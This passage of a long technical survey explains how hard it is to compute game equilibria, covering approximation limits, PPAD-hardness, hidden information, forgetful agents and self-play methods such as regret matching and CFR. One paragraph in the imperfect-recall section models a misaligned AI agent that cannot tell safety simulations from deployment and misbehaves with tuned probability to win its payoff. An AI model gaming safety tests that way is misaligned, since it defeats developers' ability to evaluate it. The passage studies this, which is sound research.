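Tang and colleagues improved on this in November 2026 with an algorithm that handles all the players together. When the number of players, m, is large enough, it limits the possible gain to 1 − σ/m, where σ can be any number below about 1.5867. If a thousand players are enough for the theorem to apply, the limit falls from 0.9990 to 0.9984.

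"Fast" here is also relative to the size of the payoff table, which at least doubles with every extra player. If the 69 agents in Anthropic's office market had only two actions each, the table would list about 6 × 10²⁰ combinations of actions. An analyst would need a more compact description of the game before running any of these algorithms.

### What an error of 0.31 means for a forecast

Suppose two agents decide whether to enter a market with room for one. As in the three-agent version, an agent gets 0 for staying out, 1 for entering alone, and −1 for entering alongside another agent. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent enters half the time.

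These payoffs span a range of 2, so ε = 0.31 on the standard scale means an agent could gain up to 0.62 by switching strategy. If both agents enter with the same probability, any probability from 14% to 86% satisfies this condition. The chance that they both enter could therefore be anywhere from 2% to 74%. With ε = 0.01, each agent's probability would have to be between 48% and 52%.

With three agents, the guarantee does not rule out any combination of strategies in this game. No agent can gain more than 1 by switching strategies, which is 0.5 on the standard scale, so every combination is a 0.5-Nash equilibrium. This includes all three agents always entering and all three never entering.

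The scale can make the approximation even rougher, because ε is a fraction of the range between the best and worst outcomes anywhere in the table. If an agent could lose $500 in the worst case and make $500 in the best, ε = 0.31 means it could miss out on up to $310, even if a typical deal is worth $12.

However, these guarantees are for the worst possible game, and an algorithm may do much better on a particular one. An analyst can easily check by computing each player's best response to the algorithm's answer and how much the player would gain by switching to it. If no player could gain more than 0.001, the answer is a 0.001-approximate equilibrium, even if the algorithm guarantees only 0.31.

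### Limits for two players

The gap between 0.31 and 0 is wide, and the sampling method explains why an ordinary PPAD-completeness proof cannot close it. If finding a 0.01-Nash equilibrium were PPAD-complete, sampling would solve every problem in PPAD in quasi-polynomial time, which most researchers think is impossible. Proving that finding an ε-Nash equilibrium is hard for a fixed ε therefore requires a more precise assumption about how hard PPAD is.

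That assumption is PPAD-ETH. It concerns End-of-the-Line, the problem of finding the end of a path in a huge graph that two circuits describe. As Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) state it in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, the assumption is that solving the problem takes time close to 2ⁿ when the circuits' descriptions have combined length n. The exponent may be smaller than n by a factor of some power of log n.

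Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2016 that, under PPAD-ETH, the sampling method is nearly the best possible for some fixed ε above 0. For example, no algorithm can reduce the log N in the exponent of the running time to (log N)^0.99. This rules out having a polynomial-time algorithm for every ε above 0. The proof does not identify the ε for which the problem is hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for ε = 0.1 remains possible.

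A technique called birthday repetition shows where the log N comes from. Suppose a network game with m players on each side, two actions per player and at most three neighbours for each player takes about 2ᵐ steps to solve. In a new game, two representatives play instead, one for each side. Each chooses a block of k players from its own side and an action for every player in the block. The representatives' choices can be tested against each other only if some players in one block have neighbours in the other. Two random blocks contain about k²/m neighbouring pairs, so k only has to be about √m, for the same reason that a small group of people often includes two with the same birthday.

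Ignoring logarithmic factors, each representative has about N = 2^√m actions, so √m is log N. The original 2ᵐ steps are then N^√m, or N^(log N), which matches the running time of the sampling method for fixed ε.

If ε is smaller, the representatives respond to weaker incentives, so the blocks can be smaller. But the standard construction then gives an exponent of only (log N)/ε, while the sampling method needs (log N)/ε². Golowich closed this gap in September 2026, in a paper whose results came from work with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The new construction has one representative choose from a few large blocks and the other from many small ones. It keeps the number of actions down by allowing the representative with the large blocks only a limited selection of action patterns.

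The result applies when ε shrinks as the game grows, but more slowly than 1/√N. It means that halving ε roughly quadruples the exponent, and that no general algorithm can do much better if the proof's assumptions are right.

### Limits for many players

In October 2026, Deng and colleagues proved a much stronger result for games with more players. Assuming PPAD-ETH, for any fixed ε below 1, even 0.99, there is a number of players for which no polynomial-time algorithm can find an ε-Nash equilibrium in every game. The ε that polynomial-time algorithms can guarantee therefore approaches 1 as the number of players grows, and better algorithms can only slow this down.

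The proof starts with a two-player game in which an ε-approximate equilibrium is hard to find for some small ε. It then builds a larger game in which even a very rough equilibrium gives a good approximate equilibrium of the original.

An outcome is a pair of actions in the original game, one for each side. In the larger game, every player submits a list of outcomes, one for each of a fixed number of rounds. All lists start with equal weight. In each round, a list's score measures how well the two actions in its current outcome would do, on average, against the actions in everybody's lists, with each list counted by its remaining weight. Lists with low scores then lose weight until the total weight has fallen by a fixed percentage. A player earns 1 if its list never loses weight, and 0 otherwise.

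If each round removes 5% of the remaining weight, less than 5% is left after 59 rounds, so the average payoff is below 0.05 whatever the players do.

Suppose that in every round a substantial part of the weight is on outcomes that score well below the best one. Then the required 5% can come entirely from these outcomes, so a player who submitted the best outcome for every round would almost certainly keep its full weight and earn 1. Any player could do this, so the players could gain more than 0.9 on average by switching, and their strategies cannot be a 0.9-Nash equilibrium.

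A 0.9-Nash equilibrium must therefore have a round in which nearly all the weight is on outcomes that score close to the best. The actions in those outcomes are nearly best responses to one another, so reading off how often each action occurs in that round gives an approximate equilibrium of the original game.

The larger game needs many players so that one player's switch barely changes the scores and random variation in the others' lists averages out. The number of players needed does not depend on how many actions the original game has, which keeps the payoff table to a manageable size in theory.

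At ε = 0.9, hard games must have at least eleven players, because a classical algorithm already guarantees an approximation of 1 − 1/m for m players. More generally, the number of players must grow at least in proportion to 1/(1−ε). Deng and colleagues show that a number quasi-polynomial in 1/(1−ε) is enough. Their formula contains constants that depend on Rubinstein's unspecified ε, so nobody can yet say whether a market with 20 agents is large enough for the result to apply.

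Finding an approximate equilibrium is hard even in games where all players have the same options and every payoff is 0 or 1. It is still hard if only one in ten players, or any other fixed share, must be unable to gain more than ε by switching strategies.

### The evidence that PPAD is hard

All these lower bounds require at least that some problems in PPAD have no efficient algorithm. Besides the failure to find one, the main evidence for this comes from cryptography. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) surveys that evidence.

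One approach turns a long calculation into a path. Take a number and square it over and over, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number whose factors are secret. Cryptographers believe that, without the factors, nobody can get the final result much faster than by doing the squarings one after another. Each vertex on the path records how far the calculation has got, along with a short proof that the work so far is correct. The end of the path contains the final result, so an efficient algorithm for End-of-the-Line would be a shortcut through the calculation. (The argument needs a further assumption, that nobody can forge the short proofs.)

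The first such results, in 2015, assumed that one can scramble a program thoroughly enough to hide how it works. Later results derive the hardness of PPAD from more standard assumptions. One is that it is sufficiently hard to solve systems of linear equations whose right-hand sides contain small random errors. Another, used by Arka Rai Choudhuri in 2026, is that it is hard to find short whole-number solutions to certain linear equations.

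An efficient algorithm for finding Nash equilibria would therefore refute several assumptions that cryptographers study for unrelated reasons. Many of these results also show that PPAD is hard on average, for problems drawn at random in a particular way, as well as in the worst case. However, the resulting games are no more like ordinary markets than the games in the PPAD-completeness proof.

This evidence is stronger support for the claim that exact equilibria are hard to compute than for the claims about rough ones. PPAD could be hard without being as hard as PPAD-ETH requires. Suppose the fastest algorithm for End-of-the-Line took 2^√n steps instead of nearly 2ⁿ. It would still be far too slow for large n. But birthday repetition produces a game with about 2^√n actions, so the algorithm's running time would be polynomial in the size of that game, and the argument against fast approximation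 would fail.

### When some of the gates fail

Golowich's lower bound assumes the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture as well as PPAD-ETH. Proofs of PPAD-hardness use games that simulate circuits, with players acting as logic and arithmetic gates. In an exact equilibrium, every gate works. But a representative that plays for thousands of gates can neglect 1% of them and lose only about 1% of its payoff, so an ε-Nash equilibrium with fixed ε guarantees only that most gates work.

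Yakov Babichenko, Christos Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured that the circuit problem remains hard anyway. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026), in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*, describe the conjecture using circuits with loops, in which every wire carries a number between 0 and 1. Under the conjecture, there are fixed ε and δ above 0 for which it is PPAD-hard to find numbers that satisfy all but a fraction δ of the gates to within ε.

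They also show that this has limits. The problem is easy for any fixed ε if more than a fifth of the gates may fail. If no gates may fail, it is hard for every fixed ε below 1/6 and easy for ε of 1/6 or more.

OpenAI announced a proof of the conjecture in a preprint dated September 25, 2026. Fortnow (2026) lists it in *OpenAI Math Collection* as a "quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD". Quasilinear means that translating an ordinary PPAD problem into one with faulty gates increases its size only by logarithmic factors. A translation that increases the size more would be enough for some purposes. For example, *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026), which studies a method of assigning people to places without money, needs only a translation that runs in polynomial time.

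Golowich's bound requires a translation that doesn't make the problem much larger. If the translation squared the problem's size, a requirement of 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n would become a requirement of only 2^√s steps for the new problem of size s = n². If OpenAI's proof is correct, Golowich's lower bound for Nash equilibria depends only on PPAD-ETH.

### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

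PPAD-ETH is named after the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which OpenAI refuted in October 2026. ETH is the assumption that 3-SAT, a standard version of satisfiability, takes at least 2^(cn) steps for formulas with n variables, where c is some constant above 0. An internal Claude model independently found a faster algorithm on October 16, which Anthropic published in *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The exponent in OpenAI's running time is proportional to n · log log n / √(log n), according to Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), so it grows only slightly more slowly than n.

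Szeider points out that every lower bound that assumed ETH lost its premise. For equilibria, the best-known example is a 2015 theorem by Mark Braverman, Young Kun Ko and Omri Weinstein that, under ETH, it takes quasi-polynomial time to find an approximate equilibrium whose total payoff is close to the best possible. Golowich's paper contains another example, a lower bound on the time needed to estimate the best score two cooperating players can achieve in a free game. In these games, a referee asks the players separate random questions and scores their answers.

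Neither result has been shown to be false, and both might still hold under a weaker assumption. The Computational Complexity post suggests assuming only that, for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps. If c is close enough to 1, bounds like these would be only slightly weaker.

The lower bounds of Rubinstein and of Deng and colleagues, and Golowich's bound for Nash equilibria, do not assume ETH. But faster algorithms for satisfiability could still refute PPAD-ETH. One can write the statement "this vertex is a solution" as a logical formula not much longer than the description of the circuits, so a faster algorithm for 3-SAT also gives a faster algorithm for End-of-the-Line. If PPAD-ETH had required 2^(cn) steps, it would have been refuted along with ETH. The new algorithms do not refute it because it allows for logarithmic factors in the exponent, and Deng and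 colleagues note that the algorithms save no more than that.

A 3-SAT algorithm that took 2^(n^0.9) steps would refute PPAD-ETH as well, but the lower bounds would weaken only gradually. If End-of-the-Line problems took 2^(n^0.9) steps, the birthday calculation would still rule out a polynomial-time algorithm for approximating equilibria to within a small fixed ε. It would no longer do so if End-of-the-Line could be solved in about 2^√n steps or fewer.

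## What does hidden information add to the difficulty?

The algorithms described so far take a payoff table as input. When agents have private information, the table can be enormous even if the game is small, because each strategy must specify what an agent would do in every situation it might face.

Suppose two agents decide whether to enter a market. Each agent's cost can take any of 20 values, and only that agent sees it. Each agent has 20 information sets, one for each cost. A complete plan chooses between entering and staying out at each information set, so each agent has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, plans. A table of both agents' plans has about 1.1 trillion entries, but the game tree has only 1,600 endpoints, one for each combination of two costs and two actions. Adding a 21st cost level for both agents would add 164 endpoints to the tree and quadruple the size of the table.

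### Using the tree instead of the table

An agent in this game can use a behavioural strategy, which gives separate probabilities for the actions at each information set. This takes only 20 numbers, instead of a probability for each of the agent's million plans. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that, for a player with perfect recall, every mixed strategy has a behavioural strategy that produces the same outcomes with the same probabilities, whatever the other players do.

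But if a player moves more than once, its expected payoff depends on products of these probabilities, which linear programming cannot handle. The sequence form avoids the problem by using the probabilities of whole sequences of a player's own moves. Suppose an agent enters a market with probability 0.6 and, if it enters, expands with probability 0.5. Its sequences have the following weights.

- Enter: 0.6
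- Stay out: 0.4
- Enter, then expand: 0.3
- Enter, then don't expand: 0.3

The weights satisfy linear equations. The first two add up to 1, and the last two add up to the weight of entering. Dividing 0.3 by 0.6 gives the probability of expanding.

In a two-player game, the probability of reaching an endpoint is one player's weight times the other's, times the probability of any chance events along the way. If x and y are the two lists of weights, the first player's expected payoff is xᵀAy. This is the same formula as for a payoff table, except that the rows and columns of A are sequences instead of plans. A player with 20 information sets and two actions at each has 41 sequences, including the empty one.

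In a zero-sum game, the first player wants the x that does best against the opponent's most damaging y. Write the equations for the weights as Ex = e and Fy = f. For a fixed x, choosing the most damaging y is a linear program, and every linear program has a dual with the same value. Replacing the opponent's problem by its dual gives a single linear program:

maximise fᵀq subject to Fᵀq ≤ Aᵀx, Ex = e and x ≥ 0.

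The list q contains one number for each of the opponent's information sets and one for the game as a whole. With 20 information sets per player, the program has 62 unknowns.

Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel developed these methods in the 1990s, as Etessami (2014) recounts in *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium*. With them, a computer can solve a two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall in time polynomial in the size of its tree. The three researchers also adapted a path-following algorithm to two-player general-sum trees, so finding an exact equilibrium of such a tree is PPAD-complete, as it is for a table.

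### Any number of players

Etessami proved that finding an ε-Nash equilibrium of a game tree with perfect recall is in PPAD for any number of players, even if ε is exponentially small. The problem is also PPAD-hard, because one can write any payoff table as a tree of about the same size.

The proof avoids listing plans by treating each information set as a separate decision-maker, but this can miss gains that require changing several decisions together. For example, an agent might plan to stay out of a market and to run its business badly if it ever entered. Entering alone would lose money because of the bad management, and improving the management alone would change nothing because the agent never enters. Neither decision-maker can gain by changing its own decision, although the agent would profit from changing both.

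Etessami therefore requires every action to have at least a tiny probability. The agent now enters occasionally, so good management raises the expected payoff, and once the management is good, entering raises it too. Under this requirement and perfect recall, a strategy that is close to optimal at each information set is also close to optimal overall. Etessami builds a continuous function from additions, multiplications and maximums whose fixed points have this property. Finding an approximate fixed point of such a function is in PPAD.

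Hidden information thus makes the game larger but does not move the problem to a harder complexity class, when size is measured by the game tree. Getting close to an exact equilibrium is also as hard as it is for games written as tables. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2026) uses Etessami's result to show that computing exact correlated equilibria of these games is in PPAD too.

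### Games too large to write down

Even the game tree can be far too large for a computer. In *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, Johanson (2013) counted the states of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, as played in an annual competition for computer programs. Each player started with $20,000 and could bet almost any whole number of dollars. The game has about 6.3 × 10¹⁶⁴ states and 6.4 × 10¹⁶¹ information sets. A standard solver would need about 10¹³⁸ yottabytes of memory (a yottabyte is a trillion terabytes).

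Most of this size comes from the number of possible bets, not the cards. An earlier version of the competition used $400 stacks and forced bets of $1 and $2, instead of $20,000 stacks and forced bets of $50 and $100. The proportions are the same, but the earlier version has only about 1.4 × 10⁵¹ states. The later one is larger because players can choose among 50 times as many bet sizes. A negotiation would grow in the same way if agents could name any price to the cent or write any sentence.

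The usual remedy is abstraction, which means solving a smaller game that resembles the original. An analyst can treat similar private information as identical or remove some actions. Johanson suggests, for example, that a program gains little by distinguishing bets of $99 and $101 from a bet of $100 when the stacks are $20,000.

Some abstractions simplify a game without introducing errors. A hold'em player can start with any of 1,326 pairs of cards, but the suits are interchangeable at that stage, so there are only 169 distinct kinds of hand. *Automated Construction of Bounded-Loss Imperfect-Recall Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games* (2018) reports that lossless abstraction was enough to solve Rhode Island Hold'em, a game with 3.1 billion nodes. Larger games need cruder abstractions, which do introduce errors.

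The three-agent market with private costs shows how such an error can change a forecast. In the symmetric equilibrium, an agent enters if its cost is below about 0.219. Suppose an analyst simplifies the game by sorting costs into two groups, below and above 0.5, and requiring agents to behave the same way throughout each group. In the symmetric equilibrium of that game, agents in the low-cost group enter 42% of the time and the others never enter.

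In the approximation, each agent enters 20.9% of the time overall, close to the correct 21.9%. But the forecast for an individual agent can be badly wrong. An agent with a cost of 0.1 enters 42% of the time in the approximation but always enters in the true equilibrium. In the full game, an agent could gain 0.031 per round by instead entering whenever its cost was below 0.25. This is 0.01 on the standard scale, so the approximation is still good by the usual measure.

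For two-player zero-sum games, researchers usually measure the error by exploitability, the amount best-responding opponents can gain against a given pair of strategies. *Abstraction Agent* (2026) computes it by applying the simplified game's strategies to the original game and finding the exact best response to each.

*Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) explains that a finer abstraction is guaranteed to give a less exploitable strategy in two-player zero-sum games if the analyst simplifies only one player's information. If the analyst simplifies both players' information, a finer abstraction can make the strategy more exploitable. Some methods bound the error, but the bound can be loose for long games. In *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games* (2014), part of the bound grows in proportion to the height of the game tree.

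### Agents that forget

So far every player has had perfect recall, but *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why AI agents may lack it. A driving assistant might have to judge a driver's skill without being allowed to store information about the driver. One agent might run as several copies that cannot share what they know. Developers may also test an agent in simulation and need it not to remember the tests. Imperfect recall also describes a team whose members cannot communicate, since one can treat the team as a single player who keeps forgetting what its other members know.

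With perfect recall, a single player can easily find the best strategy by working backwards from the end of the game tree. Koller and Megiddo showed in 1992 that without perfect recall, finding it is NP-hard, because a forgetful player can be made to solve a satisfiability problem. Suppose a formula is made of clauses such as "A or not B or C". Chance picks a clause, and a quizmaster asks the player for the values of its three variables, one at a time. The player sees only the name of the current variable and has forgotten any earlier questions. It wins if its answers make the clause true.

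The player cannot tailor its answer about B to the clause, so its plan assigns one value to each variable. The player can guarantee a win only if some assignment makes the whole formula true. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help much, because for any fixed ε below 1/8, it is NP-complete to distinguish games in which the player can reach a target payoff from games in which it must fall short by at least ε.

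Some kinds of forgetting add less difficulty. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) discusses games with A-loss recall, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. In these games, whatever a player forgets can be traced to forgetting its own earlier actions.

Absentmindedness is a more extreme kind of forgetting, in which a player cannot tell whether it has been in the same situation before. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to model safety tests. In one example, a misaligned agent gets 10 for misbehaving after deployment and 1 for behaving well. The developer runs a simulation with probability 4/5 and, if the agent behaves well, runs a second one with probability 4/5. If the agent misbehaves in a simulation, it gets 0 and the game ends.

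The agent cannot distinguish the simulations from reality, so it must behave well with the same probability p each time. Its expected payoff is

(10 − 9p)(0.2 + 0.16p + 0.64p²).

The best choice is p ≈ 0.55, which earns about 2.43. Always misbehaving earns 2, and always behaving well earns 1. This agent therefore needs to randomise, which a single player with perfect recall never needs to do. Raising p slightly from 0 lowers the payoff, so an algorithm that starts at p = 0 and looks for small improvements could stop there and wrongly predict that the agent always misbehaves.

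Tewolde and colleagues compared algorithms on 61 problems of this general kind. Gurobi, a commercial solver that is guaranteed to find the best answer if it finishes, did not converge on simulation problems with more than about 100,000 nodes or on other problems with more than about 20,000. Methods that improve a strategy in small steps handled trees with millions of nodes, often in minutes. Among the problems they highlight, these methods found the best answer wherever it is known. But Tewolde and colleagues also constructed an example in which every such method they tested settles on a strategy arbitrarily worse than the best one.

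### When no equilibrium exists

With two or more players, forgetting can also leave a game with no equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues describe a penalty kick in which the shooter picks a side before the whistle and again just before kicking, having forgotten the first choice. The shot can score only if the two choices match. Suppose a goal is worth 2 to the shooter, a save 0 and a mismatch −1, and the goalkeeper's payoffs are the opposite.

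If the goalkeeper jumps left more than half the time, the shooter should choose right both times, but then the goalkeeper should always jump right. The same holds with the sides reversed. If the goalkeeper jumps each way half the time, the shooter earns 1 by always choosing the same side and avoiding mismatches, but then the goalkeeper should always jump to that side. So no pair of behavioural strategies is an equilibrium.

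Nash's theorem still applies to mixed strategies. The shooter could toss a coin before the game and follow it at both decisions, which is an equilibrium if the goalkeeper jumps each way half the time. However, the shooter has to remember the result of the toss. For an agent that keeps no record between sessions, behavioural strategies are the realistic ones, and an analyst who assumes them might be searching for an equilibrium that doesn't exist.

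Checking in advance whether a game has a Nash equilibrium is believed to be harder than solving an NP-complete problem. Tewolde and colleagues proved that distinguishing games with an equilibrium from games without even an ε-Nash equilibrium is Σ₂ᵖ-complete when ε can shrink as the game grows, even for two-player zero-sum games. Computer scientists expect Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems to stay hard even for a machine that could solve any NP problem instantly.

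One alternative is a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which an agent considers changing only one decision at a time and holds the rest fixed. Such an equilibrium always exists, and finding an approximate one is PPAD-complete. But it may predict a capable agent's behavior poorly. Suppose an agent chooses left or right twice, without remembering the first choice. It earns 2 for right both times, 1 for left both times and nothing for a mismatch. Choosing left both times earns less than choosing right both times, but it is still an equilibrium in this weaker sense, because changing either decision alone causes a mismatch.

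### Copies of the same agent

Several cars may run the same driving software, and several traders the same agent. In *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025) find no sharp distinction between an absentminded agent, several copies of one agent, and identical agents that all play the same strategy.

A forecast can be narrower when copies of an agent cannot tell one another apart. In the original market-entry game without costs, three such copies must all enter with the same probability, so one cannot be the designated entrant while the other two stay out. If each copy works for a different owner, the only remaining equilibrium is the symmetric one, in which each enters 29.3% of the time. If a single owner wants to maximise the total payoff, the best common probability is only about 14%. The analyst therefore has to know whose interests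 the copies serve.

A symmetric equilibrium is not generally easier to find. Tewolde and colleagues show that finding one is PPAD-complete for general-sum games, although they give a polynomial-time method for two-player zero-sum games.

### Many steps with partial observation

Deployed agents often act repeatedly in a changing situation that each sees only in part. Researchers model this with a partially observable stochastic game. At every step, each agent receives a private signal about the current state and chooses an action. The payoffs and the next state depend on the current state and all the agents' actions. When all agents have the same payoffs, planning researchers call this model a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Garrido-Merchán, 2026, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*).

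A game's description can be much shorter than its game tree. Suppose an agent acts ten times and receives one of two signals between consecutive actions. By its last action, it could have received any of 512 sequences of signals. Over all ten actions it has 1,023 information sets, even if we distinguish them only by the signals received. If it has two actions to choose from at each information set, it has about 10³⁰⁸ possible plans.

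Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that planning in such games is NEXP-hard, even if the agents share a single goal. NEXP consists of problems whose solutions may take exponential time to check. Some of these problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so no NEXP-hard problem has one, whereas hardness for PPAD or NP rules out such an algorithm only under an unproved assumption. The 2002 result concerns the best joint plan, and some other equilibrium might be easier to find. *Partially Observed, Multi-objective Markov Games* (2014) cites a proof that even finding a plan within ε of the best is NP-hard.

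Partial observation accounts for the added difficulty. *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford, 2022) considers games in which every agent sees the state and later rewards count for less. Although these games never end, finding an equilibrium in which each agent's choice depends only on the current state is in PPAD.

### Not knowing the game

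Except where no equilibrium exists, the difficulties so far are computational. The analyst knows the game, and a powerful enough computer could solve it. But if the analyst doesn't know the agents' payoffs or what they observe, no amount of computing power can reveal which game they are playing.

Game theorists can account for some of this ignorance in the computation by treating each agent's payoffs as private information drawn from a known probability distribution, as the market-entry example did with costs. This makes the game larger. If each of 20 agents could have any of ten sets of payoffs, there would be 10²⁰ combinations. The analyst still has to know the distribution.

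Another option is to infer the agents' payoffs from their behaviour. But *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) points out that many different payoffs can explain the same play, even if an analyst observes an equilibrium exactly. Suppose three agents each enter a market 29.3% of the time. This fits a game in which a lone entrant makes $1 and agents that enter together lose $1 each, but it fits equally well if the amounts are $1,000. If the marketplace then introduces an entry fee of 50 cents, the equilibrium rate drops to 13.4% in the first case and hardly changes in the second. An analyst could distinguish the two cases by observing play with a fee, but not by collecting more observations without one.

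The problem gets worse if the agents make mistakes. In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) study agents that usually choose better actions but sometimes choose worse ones. A higher "temperature" means more frequent mistakes. Doubling both the payoffs and the temperature leaves behaviour unchanged, so an analyst cannot distinguish careless agents with a lot at stake from careful agents with little at stake unless something else fixes the scale of the payoffs. Virk and colleagues assume a scale, which lets them estimate the relative payoffs and the temperature together.

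An analyst must also know what each agent sees and remembers, since this determines its information sets. A developer could change an agent's memory in a software update without telling anybody, and the effect can be surprising. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) describes a game in which giving one player perfect recall makes both players worse off.

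## Why does self-play find equilibria in two-player zero-sum games but not in general?

If training took the agents to an equilibrium, an analyst would not need to solve the game. In two-player zero-sum games, several simple self-play methods are guaranteed to approach an equilibrium if we average the strategies used so far instead of taking the latest one. In other games, the same methods can cycle forever.

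### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed the oldest of these procedures, fictitious play, in 1949. In every round, each player plays a best response to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions. Let A be the table of payoffs to the first player and yₜ the vector of counts of the second player's actions in the first t rounds. The first player then chooses the action with the largest entry in Ayₜ. The second player does the equivalent with the first player's counts.

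Suppose two players use this rule to play rock-paper-scissors and both break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors, so they always make the same choice. The last three columns show the total each action would have earned against the opponent's play so far.

| Round | Both play | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | paper | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | paper | −2 | 1 | 1 |
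| 4 | paper | −3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | scissors | −2 | 0 | 2 |

Wang (2025) works out the rest of the pattern in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*. The players choose rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on. After 9 rounds, each has played rock once, paper 3 times and scissors 5 times. After 900 rounds, the counts are 280, 300 and 320. The frequencies approach the equilibrium of one third each.

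Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that this happens in every two-player zero-sum game. If a game has several equilibria, the frequencies approach the set of equilibria but may never settle on one of them, as Moon (2026) shows in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*.

For a long time, nobody knew how fast the procedure converges. In the example, a best response to the frequencies wins 0.22 per round after 9 rounds and 0.022 after 900, so the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√t. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that it shrinks at least this fast in every two-player zero-sum game, which would mean that halving the error takes at most four times as many rounds. Robinson's argument guarantees only a much slower rate, at which halving the error in a game with ten actions per player could take 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, times as many rounds.

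Karlin's conjecture is false. Daskalakis and Pan refuted one version of it in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014), but their example works only if ties are broken in the most damaging way. Wang then found a game with ten actions per player in which no ties occur after the first round and the error shrinks only as t^(−1/3). Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono extended this to t^(−1/k) for every whole number k ≥ 2 in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (November 2026), and the Lean proof checker has verified their proof. In their game with 76 actions per player, halving the error takes about 256 times as many rounds. The rate Karlin expected does hold for some families of games, including generalised versions of rock-paper-scissors, but there is no general account of which games have it.

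### Regret matching

Regret matching has a better guarantee. Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, describe two versions, of which this is the simpler. For each action k, the player keeps a running total R(k) of how much more it would have earned by always playing k. In the next round it chooses among the actions with positive totals, with probabilities proportional to those totals:

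p(k) = R⁺(k) / Σⱼ R⁺(j),

where R⁺ means that negative totals count as 0. If no total is positive, the player may choose in any way it likes.

Suppose a player starts with rock and loses to paper. Paper would have tied and scissors would have won, so the regrets for rock, paper and scissors are 0, 1 and 2. In round 2, the player chooses paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. Suppose it plays scissors and loses to rock. The total regrets become 1, 3 and 2, and the probabilities become 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. If it then plays paper and beats rock, the totals for rock and scissors fall because both would have done worse, leaving 0, 3 and 0. The player is then certain to choose paper in round 4.

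Pythagoras' theorem explains why regret stays small. Think of the positive totals as a vector R, and of the regrets that the next round adds as a vector r. Each entry of r is an action's payoff minus the player's expected payoff, so the average of r, weighted by the player's own probabilities, is 0. Those probabilities are proportional to R, so r is at right angles to R. The squared length of R therefore grows by at most the squared length of r, which is at most mΔ² if there are m actions and payoffs span a range of Δ. After T rounds, R is no longer than Δ√(mT), so the average regret is at most

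Δ√(m/T).

In rock-paper-scissors, this guarantees an average regret in expected payoffs below 0.01 after 120,000 rounds, whatever the opponent does. Luck in the actual draws adds an error that also shrinks over time. Fictitious play has no such guarantee, because an opponent who knows the rule can predict the player's next move.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

When players have private information, there are far too many complete plans to keep a regret total for each. In *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007) instead run a separate copy of regret matching at each information set, a method called counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR).

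At each information set, CFR compares the expected payoff of always taking a given action there with that of the current strategy. It multiplies the difference by the probability that chance and the other players would lead to that point if the player tried to get there. CFR leaves out the player's own probability of getting there so that the player keeps learning about situations it currently avoids. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that a player's overall regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at its information sets, so making each of those small keeps overall regret small.

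In a tiny poker game, two players each put in one chip and draw a card from a jack, a queen and a king. The first player can check, in which case the higher card wins, or bet one more chip. After a bet, the second player can fold or call. In round 1 of training, both players choose each action half the time.

A first player with the jack loses 1 chip by checking. Betting wins 1 if the opponent folds and loses 2 if they call, for an average of −0.5. The current half-and-half strategy averages −0.75, so the regret is +0.25 for betting and −0.25 for checking. In round 2, the player therefore always bets with the jack.

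But the second player has been learning too and now calls with a queen or king, so the bluff loses 2 chips every time, when checking would have lost only 1. This raises the total for checking to 0.75 and leaves the total for betting at 0.25, so in round 3 the player bluffs a quarter of the time. (These numbers leave out the 1/3 chance of drawing a jack, which scales them all equally.) In the game's only equilibrium, the first player bluffs with a jack one time in three, and the average strategy over many rounds approaches this.

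Zinkevich and colleagues used CFR on a simplified version of two-player limit hold'em with 1.65 trillion states, about a hundred times as many as earlier methods could handle. Two billion rounds took less than 14 days on four processors. Within the simplified game, the resulting strategy could be exploited for 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand, whereas a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths. The general bound on CFR's regret is too loose to explain this success, because for a game of this size and this many rounds, the bound on average regret is about a thousand times the whole range of payoffs.

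### Why averages approach an equilibrium

Small regret leads to an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game. To see why, suppose the players have used strategies x₁, …, x_T and y₁, …, y_T, with averages x̄ and ȳ. Let v be the first player's average payoff, so the second player's is −v.

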